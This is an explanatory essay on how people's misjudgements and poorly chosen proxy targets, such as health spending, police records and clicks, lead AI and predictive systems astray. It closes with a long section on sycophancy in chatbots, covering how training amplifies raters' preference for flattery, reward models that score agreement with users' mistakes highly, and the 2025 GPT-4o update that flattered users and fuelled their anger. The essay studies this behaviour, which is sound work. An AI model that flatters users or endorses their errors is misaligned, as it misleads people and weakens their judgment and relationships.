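People make the same mistake about other people's lives. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked students in the Midwest and southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of a similar student in one of the two regions. The Californians rated themselves no more satisfied than the Midwesterners did, but students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied.

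Students expected Californians to be more satisfied with their lives, mostly because of the climate and cultural life. Californians were happier with their weather, but weather affected people's overall satisfaction less than students assumed when comparing the two regions. Schkade and Kahneman called this the *focusing illusion*. A comparison draws attention to whatever differs, and people then give it more weight than it has in daily life.

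Someone who moves to California for the sunshine, expecting to be happier, might get the sunshine and be no happier. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, cited this illusion and people's failure to foresee how well they will adapt as reasons to consider judging policies by measured experience instead of stated preferences. This would avoid errors of prediction, but only by treating experience as what matters.

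### Projecting the present onto the future

Predictions also depend on how people feel when they make them. *Projection bias* is the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones, as the Happier Lives Institute defines it. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave it a simple form in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003):

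predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Here α measures the strength of the bias. At 0, people predict their future tastes correctly, and at 1, they assume their tastes won't change. Suppose a sandwich is worth $10 to a hungry shopper and $2 to the same shopper after dinner. If α = 0.5, the hungry shopper expects a sandwich to be worth $6 after dinner, so they pay $4 for one that turns out to be worth only $2 to them.

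The economists' main example was *Predicting Hunger* (1998), a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. Some were hungry when they chose, and others had just eaten.

| | Chose an unhealthy snack for after lunch | Chose an unhealthy snack for late afternoon |
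|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 42% | 78% |
| Not hungry when choosing | 26% | 56% |

The workers understood that they would want different things at different times, since both groups chose more unhealthy snacks for the afternoon. But their choices also depended on how hungry they were on the day they chose, which should not have affected what they wanted for a week later.

### Favouring the immediate

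Read and van Leeuwen had workers order snacks in advance, then let them change their minds when the snacks arrived. Many who had ordered fruit took something unhealthy instead. Some had probably underestimated how hungry they would be, but people also give extra weight to whatever they can have immediately. Economists often model this *present bias* by multiplying every later benefit by a number below 1.

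Suppose chocolate gives eight units of pleasure when eaten, fruit gives ten units of better health later, and a person multiplies the value of any future benefit by 0.7. A week in advance, both benefits are in the future, so the person prefers the fruit, which is worth 7, to the chocolate, which is worth 5.6. When the snacks arrive, the fruit is still worth 7 but the chocolate is now worth 8, so the person switches to the chocolate without having learned anything new.

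Kahneman and colleagues think total experience should count equally whenever it occurs, so they would consider any extra weight on the present a mistake. Most economists disagree, because a person can care less about later benefits without being inconsistent. Reversals like the one over the snacks are harder to defend, but we can't tell from them whether the person really wants the fruit or the chocolate. A system that observed only the choices made in the office at four in the afternoon would learn that people want chocolate. Some methods of inferring preferences try to account for such reversals.

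### People want more than happiness

Most of this research treats a choice as a mistake if it leaves people less happy than they expected. Kahneman and colleagues cautioned that experienced utility is not the right measure for every outcome, and that deciding where it applies requires a separate value judgment.

There is evidence that people do not always try to maximise their happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people to imagine choosing, for example, between a well-paid job that left little time for sleep and a lower-paid job that left more. People usually, but not always, said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier. Their choices also depended on factors such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives and their family's happiness. Mistaken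 predictions can't explain this gap, because the researchers compared people's choices with those same people's predictions of what would make them happier.

An academic may likewise want tenure to finish a book. If she gets it and is no happier, she made a mistake only if she wanted it for the happiness. One way to find out is to tell her how little tenure changed other people's happiness and see if she still wants it. The same kind of test could separate factual errors from values in the public's fear of nuclear power.

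### When there is no settled preference

Better information can correct a person's preference only if the person has one. The political scientist Philip Converse found reason to doubt that people always do in surveys that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed their answers, as he reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). If their opinions had been changing gradually, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did. On most issues, the older answers predicted just as well.

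When people were asked about the government's role in housing and electricity, a minority seemed to hold firm views and the rest seemed to answer at random. Researchers call such random answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change sharply when people can answer "I don't know". The political scientist Christopher Achen (1975) replied that vague questions could produce equally unstable answers from people with real opinions. If so, averaging several of a person's noisy answers would help reveal their opinion, but it would not help with people who have none.

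People can also give firm answers that contradict each other. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two of the psychologists behind the causes-of-death study, showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- Bet A has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet B has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

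Bet A pays $3.95 on average and bet B pays $3.94. Many people chose safer bets like A over bets like B, but set a higher minimum selling price for bets like B. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

Suppose a woman chooses bet A over bet B but values A at $3.80 and B at $6.50. If she will trade at these prices, a trader can sell B to her for $6.50, let her swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3.80. She then has neither bet and is $2.70 poorer, and the trader can repeat the process.

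Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who choose between bets look mainly at the chance of winning, while people who set a price start from the prize and don't adjust far enough. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to discredit the finding, partly by using real money, but got the same result. In experiments by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990), however, preference reversals mostly disappeared after a trader had exploited participants a few times. It is hard to say whether the participants discovered what they had wanted all along or settled on a preference to avoid losing money.

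In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often form a preference while answering a question, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate. Some preferences, such as not wanting an electric shock, exist before anyone asks. But for an unfamiliar or difficult choice, people may have no preference that is independent of how someone asks.

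If people rating a chatbot choose one answer in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score, a developer who collects comparisons and one who collects scores will train their systems to pursue different things. Ghafouri and colleagues think a rater who prefers an answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They would treat the data differently if the rater had no view, or if the choice depended on wording or on which answer came first. A single rating looks the same in all these cases, so the developer would have to ask again in another way.

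A system that takes people's choices and answers at face value could draw these false conclusions:

| Error | Direction | What the system would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering peaks and endings | Too little weight on duration | People prefer a longer painful episode if it ends gently |
| Overestimating lasting feelings | Setbacks seem worse than they turn out to be | Avoiding a setback is worth almost any cost |
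| Focusing illusion | Too much weight on whatever differs | Better weather would make people much happier |
| Projection bias | Future tastes seem too much like present ones | A hungry shopper will want as much food after dinner |
| Present bias | Too much weight on immediate benefits | People don't care much about their health |
| Constructed preference or no preference | Depends on the question | People had a settled preference before anyone asked |

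## When a system is given the wrong problem or the wrong target

People who misjudge dangers or needs can give an AI system the wrong problem. Statisticians usually worry about two kinds of error: finding something that isn't there and missing something that is. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) analysed a third, solving the wrong problem, in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*.

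The US Social Security Administration's phone-fraud check was an example of a system given the wrong problem, and lower error rates would not have revealed the mistake. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper in the journal Management Science, proposed that planners set opposing accounts of a problem against each other before choosing one. This should help when planners disagree about the problem, but less when they have all misread the same statistic.

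### How a vague concern becomes a target

A machine-learning model needs a *target variable*, the quantity it learns to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a team arrived at one. Passi spent six months as a data scientist at a large American internet company. One of its subsidiaries, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

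CarCorp's staff disagreed about what made a lead good, but settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the customer. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team used credit scores as a substitute. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores without customers' consent, and it had approximate ranges for only about a tenth of its leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that dealers rarely financed anyone with a score below 500. The team therefore defined a good lead as a customer with a score above 500, and the model's task was to predict whether each customer's score was above that threshold.

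For customers near the cutoff, the model did little better than chance. The team considered buying more data but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first, and the company halted the project two months later. By then, a business analyst was blaming the difficulty of distinguishing between bad credit scores, which was not part of the original problem.

The change of target would also have affected customers. A system that matched people to dealers might have found a lender for someone with a score of 480, while a system that looked for scores above 500 would have discarded the application. But matching would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Passi and Barocas do not think either target is clearly fairer, and they report that the team never explicitly debated the question.

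Governments and companies make similar substitutions when the stakes are higher. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages about systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They found 47 such applications and studied eight closely, including these:

| What decision-makers want to know | What the system predicts |
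|---|---|
| Will this child suffer maltreatment? | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
| Is it risky to release this defendant before trial? | Another arrest within two years, or a missed court date |
| Is this borrower creditworthy? | Repayment or future salary |
| Does this patient need extra care? | Health spending |

Even a perfect prediction may be of the wrong thing. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions need only a forecast, like the decision to carry an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like this. A college that knows which students will probably drop out still doesn't know which of them a tutor would help. A judge who sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025)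 also argue that designers should treat predictive systems as interventions that change people's lives, and judge them by the results.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. That seems too sweeping, because the officials and hand-written rules these systems replace also have poor targets, which are often unstated. An explicit target can at least be easier for outsiders to check. But developers usually offer evidence that the system predicts its target accurately, which does not address the objection.

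### A budget for two hazards

An invented example shows how accurately pursuing the wrong figures can make matters worse. Suppose people think hazard A kills 500 people a year and hazard B kills 300. In fact, A kills 50 and B kills 1,000. An agency has ten units of money, and each unit spent on a hazard removes a tenth of it.

If the agency ignores the estimates and splits the money evenly, it prevents half the deaths from each hazard and saves 25 + 500 = 525 lives. Suppose it instead uses a system that finds the best plan according to the estimates. Each unit spent on A appears to save 50 lives and each unit spent on B appears to save 30, so the system spends everything on A. The system predicts that this will save 500 lives, but it actually saves 50.

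| Units spent on A | Units spent on B | Lives saved according to the estimates | Lives actually saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 400 | 525 |
| 8 | 2 | 460 | 240 |
| 10 | 0 | 500 | 50 |

Each unit moved from B to A is estimated to save 20 more lives but actually saves 95 fewer. An agency that followed its estimates only partway, with eight units on A, would save more lives than one that followed them fully. Anyone who judged the system by the estimated figures would see steady improvement.

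The harm comes from ranking the hazards wrongly, not from the size of the errors. If people thought that B killed 600, the system would spend everything on B and save 1,000 lives, the best possible result, even though both estimates would be badly wrong. People who overestimated every hazard tenfold would also divide this budget correctly, but they might take too much money from schools to fund it.

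The example also assumes that the tenth unit spent on a hazard saves as many lives as the first. Suppose instead that each unit halves the remaining deaths from a hazard. According to the estimates, the first unit spent on A saves 250 lives and the second saves 125, which is less than the 150 saved by the first unit spent on B. The system splits the money evenly and saves 1,017 lives, only 19 fewer than it would with the true figures.

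Diminishing returns do not always protect this well. If each unit removes a tenth of what remains, the system spends seven units on A and three on B and saves about 297 lives, compared with 430 for an even split. So stronger optimisation does the most damage when people have ranked the options wrongly and nothing discourages the system from putting everything into the top-ranked one.

### Need measured by health spending

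Many American health systems use software to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product and had unusual access to its inputs, scores and target. The software used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost the following year. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the extra care automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile.

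The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more kidney failure. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients.

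Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain why Black patients received less care. The researchers suggest that travel, work and childcare keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor, and that distrust of doctors and discrimination by them also reduce care. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate the needs of people who receive too little care. The software underestimated Black patients' needs even though its inputs excluded race.

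The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. They looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
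| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Nearly twice as many Black patients reached the top group when the model predicted illness instead of total costs. A developer could easily have thought the choice between the three models was minor, because all of them were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted costs, without using a more sophisticated algorithm or different input data. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

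Doctors had the final say over most enrolments but corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program. They would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if doctors had chosen those with the worst predicted health. A doctor who sees only the patients the software recommends also cannot notice the sick patients it leaves out.

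The new target, a count of chronic conditions, is better because it is closer to the program's purpose, but it is still a proxy that does not directly measure who would benefit. A patient with five illnesses that the program can't improve may gain less from it than a patient with one illness that it can.

### Threats measured by police records

Police software that forecasts crime has a similar problem, because police records depend on where officers look as well as where people commit crimes. Passi and Barocas point out that developers often test such a model against records made the same way as its training data. If the records miss crimes in one district, the test misses them too, and the model appears accurate.

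In a 2016 article for Significance magazine, Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) examined PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where the next crimes will occur from the time and place of earlier ones. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) summarises the article. PredPol's developers had published its algorithm, so Lum and Isaac could run it on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate where drug use really happened, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's census.

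Lum and Isaac estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police had recorded drug crimes mostly in a few poorer, largely non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With those extra records added, the program rated crime in the same places as even more likely.

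PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left out drug offences because officers could enforce drug laws selectively. HRDAG replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the researchers had chosen drug crime because surveys offered an independent check on police records, and that records of other crimes could be skewed too.

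Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how such a loop develops in a simple model. One officer covers two districts. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in district A and a black ball for each crime on record in district B, starting with at least one of each. The process then repeats every day:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching district and puts the ball back.
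2. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
3. The next day's draw uses the new mixture.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the officer should divide visits equally in the long run, but the model does not guarantee this. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of visits is equally likely, so a few lucky finds in the first weeks can permanently affect how visits are divided. Even a slight difference in crime rates leads to a more extreme outcome. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits to B approaches 100%.

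The loop is much weaker if residents report crimes themselves, because those reports reach the police wherever the officer happens to be. In the model, one weight determines how much residents' reports count compared with crimes the officer finds. With the same rates of 10% and 11%, the formula in the paper gives these results:

| Weight on residents' reports | Share of visits to district A in the long run |
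|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6%, which matches its share of crime |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

The loop should therefore matter most for offences such as drug possession, which usually enter the records only when an officer finds them, and much less for burglary or car theft. This gives PredPol a good reason to leave out drug crime. But the calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crimes at the same rate as they occur, and HRDAG doubts that they do. Ensign and colleagues also proposed giving less weight to crimes that officers find in places where the system was already likely to send them, so that more frequent police visits alone don't make a district's record grow.

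In a randomised field trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) had officers follow either the software's forecasts or those of human crime analysts. The Markup (2021) reports that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests either way. Brantingham and Mohler were founders of PredPol, but random assignment makes the comparison stronger than a simulation. The result suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts it replaced. It doesn't show whether either matched the real pattern of crime, since the analysts also worked from police records.

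*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler et al., 2024) shows that extra information can improve a model's predictions of a proxy while making its predictions of the real outcome worse. Suppose two people behave identically, but one lives where police patrol heavily. Police are more likely to arrest that person, so adding addresses improves a model's predictions of arrests. If its users treat those predictions as forecasts of crime, they may be better off leaving addresses out.

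### Wants measured by clicks

Social media and video companies often choose what to show people by predicting what they will click on, watch or reply to. These actions, called *engagement*, are a proxy for what people want, but the two can differ. For example, people sometimes stay up later than they wanted to watching videos.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user whose decisions come from two systems. One is impulsive and continues to the next item if it is tempting enough. The other considers whether the next item is worth the time, but decides only when the impulsive system does not continue. The platform's goal in the model is to make the user happy, but it can observe only how long the user stays.

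A simplified version of the model shows why that is not enough. Suppose a feed has ten items worth the user's time, each of which leaves the user 1 unit better off. Every further item leaves the user 1 unit worse off, and after each item there is a 50% chance that the user impulsively watches another. The average session then lasts 11 items, one too many, and leaves the user 9 units better off.

The platform could raise the average session to 19 items in two ways, and it would observe the same increase either way. If it finds eight more worthwhile items, the user's gain is 17. If it keeps the same ten worthwhile items but makes the feed so tempting that the chance of carrying on rises to 90%, the user's gain is only 1.

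If the platform raises the chance to 95%, sessions last 29 items and leave the user 9 units worse off. A user who realises this may delete the app, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call going "cold turkey". A platform that judged each change by session length would see only improvements until people suddenly left.

So whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the platform gets it. Similarly, with the two hazards, stronger optimisation helped when the ranking was right and hurt when it was wrong. The model does not show how often real platforms make the harmful changes.

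Milli and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed users what they wanted to see in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which was published in a journal in 2025. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected about ten posts that the algorithm had chosen for each person. For comparison, they collected about ten of the latest posts from accounts the person followed, which is roughly what the person would have seen without ranking. Participants said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

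Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for political posts.

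The researchers also re-ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove posts from the other political side, which could narrow people's view of politics. People's stated preferences may also be poorly informed. Some participants may have said they disliked angry posts because that seemed respectable, and others may have been glad afterwards that an unpleasant post told them something important. The audit shows that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, which is a reason to doubt engagement as a target but doesn't prove that people's answers were right.

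### Mistakes, shortcuts and profit

A poor target does not prove that anyone made a mistake. CarCorp's team knew that a credit score was only a stand-in for a dealer's decision, but used it because dealers would not share their records and better data cost money. With those records, they would presumably have gone back to their earlier target. Learning more about how scores differ from decisions would not have changed their choice, because they already understood the difference.

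Other targets benefit their owners but serve some other people badly. Passi and Barocas discuss colleges that predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. A college can give one poor student a full scholarship of $20,000, or split the money among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees. By one published estimate, splitting the money earns the college an extra $240,000 over four years. If the college's managers want that money, the system is doing what they intended, and people who think the scholarship should go to the poor student disagree with the managers' values.

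One way to separate these explanations is to ask what the people in charge would do if they learned the facts and could change the target without effort or expense. If they would change it because they had believed something false, the target came from a misjudgement. If they already knew it was poor and would replace it, inconvenience or expense had stopped them. If they would keep it, they probably want something other than what they claim.

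The health software seems to involve all of these. Spending figures were already in the insurance claims, and the rest of the industry used them too. The program was partly meant to save money, so the target also served the buyers' interests. But when Obermeyer and colleagues reported the disparity, the manufacturer checked it and began working on a new target. This suggests that its staff had not realised how badly spending measured need, although the threat of bad publicity could have produced the same response.

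The cause is harder to identify in social media, because advertisers pay for attention and a company might knowingly keep a target that makes users unhappy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan gave their imaginary platform good intentions to show that the problem could arise without the profit motive. An honest mistake is therefore possible, but this is little evidence about the motives of any real company. We would learn more by checking whether a company kept ranking by engagement after its own tests showed that users regretted the time they spent.

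Developers can check for a bad target before they release a system. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends testing whether a proposed target also predicts related outcomes, as health spending ought to predict illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could run this test because they had patients' medical records as well as their bills. Lum and Isaac, who studied drug crime, had to build a substitute from surveys. There may be no better way to check what people want from a social media feed than to ask them.

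## When raters' mistakes become the reward

Asking people to judge answers works badly if they like an answer for the wrong reason. For example, a user might show a chatbot her plan for a café and say she is sure it will make money, but the plan leaves out the rent. Raters compare two answers, one that praises the plan and one that points out the missing rent. They may pick the praise because it feels supportive, or because they missed the rent too. If most raters choose the praise, the reward model learns to score praise higher, and training makes the chatbot praise more plans.

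This is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or sound advice. Researchers have studied it more closely than most shared mistakes, partly because they can often check whether the user was right. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found in existing rating data that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) then worked out what happens when a model is trained on such a preference.

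### How a 60% preference becomes 98% of answers

Suppose the chatbot can give only the flattering answer or the honest one, and at first gives each half the time. Raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time. The standard choice formula with b = 1 gives the flattering answer a higher reward than the honest one, by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

Training raises the average reward but charges a penalty for departing from the starting model. Let p be the share of flattering answers before training, q the share afterwards, and t the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the q that maximises:

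average reward − t × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. At the best q, a slightly higher share of flattery would add exactly as much penalty as reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + reward gap/t

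The odds of flattery are q/(1 − q), so this is the same as:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap/t)

With even starting odds and t = 0.1, the new odds of flattery are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The chatbot now flatters about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the honest answer.

| Penalty t | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
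| 0.1 | 98% |

At t = 1 the chatbot reproduces the raters' split, and with any weaker penalty it exaggerates the split. These numbers are invented and the case is idealised. A real chatbot can produce countless answers, its reward model learns from limited data, and training only approximates the best solution.

The training enlarges the majority's preference whether or not the majority is wrong. If 60% of raters had chosen the honest answer, the same training would have cut flattery to 2%. If the two answers differed only in warmth and 60% of raters preferred the warmer one, nobody would have made a mistake, but the other 40% would almost never get the tone they liked.

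### What decides the direction

Real chatbots can flatter in many ways, and a reward model scores each differently. Shapira and colleagues proved that the direction in which training changes flattery depends on a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise together. The two quantities are whether an answer agrees with the user's false belief and exp(reward/t), the weight that training gives the answer. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to have the higher weights among everything the starting model might say, and rarer if honest answers do.

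When the penalty is strong and training changes little, comparing the average reward of agreeing answers with that of honest ones is enough. With a weaker penalty, the averages can be misleading. Suppose a chatbot has ten equally common ways to agree with someone who wants to stop taking a medicine. Raters slightly prefer nine of them to the honest answer, by 60% to 40%, but the tenth is so reckless that they reject it 999 times in 1,000. That one answer brings the average reward for agreement below the reward for honesty.

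If half the chatbot's answers agreed with the user before training, a very strong penalty of t = 10 leaves agreement at 49.7%, so flattery seems to decline slightly. With a weaker penalty of t = 0.1, agreement reaches 98%, as training has removed the reckless answer and then favoured the nine mild ones. A developer who checked only the average reward, or only a lightly trained model, would have expected agreement to fall.

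The amount of flattery after training also depends on the starting model. If it already gives the right answer and almost never agrees with the user's mistake, training has little flattery to amplify. But the starting rate has to be very low. With the 0.405 gap and t = 0.1, a chatbot that flatters 1% of the time before training will do so 37% of the time afterwards, while one that starts at 0.1% will reach only about 5%.

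Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. This *best-of-N* method amplifies flattery similarly. In the café example, the flattering answer is chosen whenever it appears, however small the reward gap, so six attempts are enough to produce it 98% of the time.

### What reward models score highly

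Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified challenge, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

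These reward models usually scored the correction higher, but the exceptions were common enough to matter. The researchers then had another model generate answers and picked the highest-scoring one. Picking from more answers produced more agreement on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less on the rest, as the theory predicts. The questions had known answers, so the reward was clearly mistaken where it favoured agreement. The test cannot show how often this happens when people ask for advice on their lives.

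Reward models also learn errors that their raters did not make. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time on average across the five features, and more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness.

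The reward models' training data probably explains the jargon. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons. The reward models seem to have learned from this slight preference to reward jargon in general, much as in Dragan's emoji example.

A reward model's strong preference is not always an error. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.

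Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen flattering answers a little less often than people did. This is a worse result by the study's measure, which treats the human majority as correct. But if people are wrong to favour flattery, a reward model that agrees with them less could be an improvement.

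### Why people reward agreement

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sharing the belief has the strongest effect when users rate the answers to their own requests, since they certainly hold it. They did not test this, but many chatbots collect ratings from their users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people in that position. They first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase.

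Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had published the underlying counts in a preprint of the same title. On general requests for advice, human advisers approved in 39% of the answers that took a clear position, while the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models approved of the writer in 51% of these cases and people in 0%, so a ratio can't be calculated. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* says the 49% figure covers both the general requests and the Reddit posts.

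Most answers took no clear position, though, and the researchers left them out because human judges could not classify them reliably. Of all answers to the advice requests, GPT-4o's explicitly approved in 19% of cases and people's in 12%. By that count, most models still approved more often than people, but two of the 11 no longer clearly did.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had sided against them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take one side or the other.

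| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, after approval compared with disapproval | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the approving answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to use it again. Those told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute no more than it did for those who thought it came from an AI.

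These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies, which could have made people feel guiltier than they should. For the real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may have been right. The imagined disputes had an outside verdict, although it came from strangers on Reddit. All the experiments measured people's intentions right after a single exchange, not what they later did.

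The quality ratings matter most for training because they resemble the feedback that developers collect. Preferring the approving chatbot is not necessarily a mistake, since someone may sensibly want comfort after a quarrel. But Stanford University reports that participants considered both kinds of AI equally objective, and some called the approving chatbot fair or honest. Those who took its answers for impartial opinions were mistaken. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users might stop preferring flattery once they could recognize it. Checking whether they do would be a good test of how much of their approval rested on that mistake.

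### The GPT-4o update

A model can become sycophantic when users' approval is part of its reward, as OpenAI found in the spring of 2025. On 24 April, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

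The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update after its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward was training the model to win.

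By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April. Three days later OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

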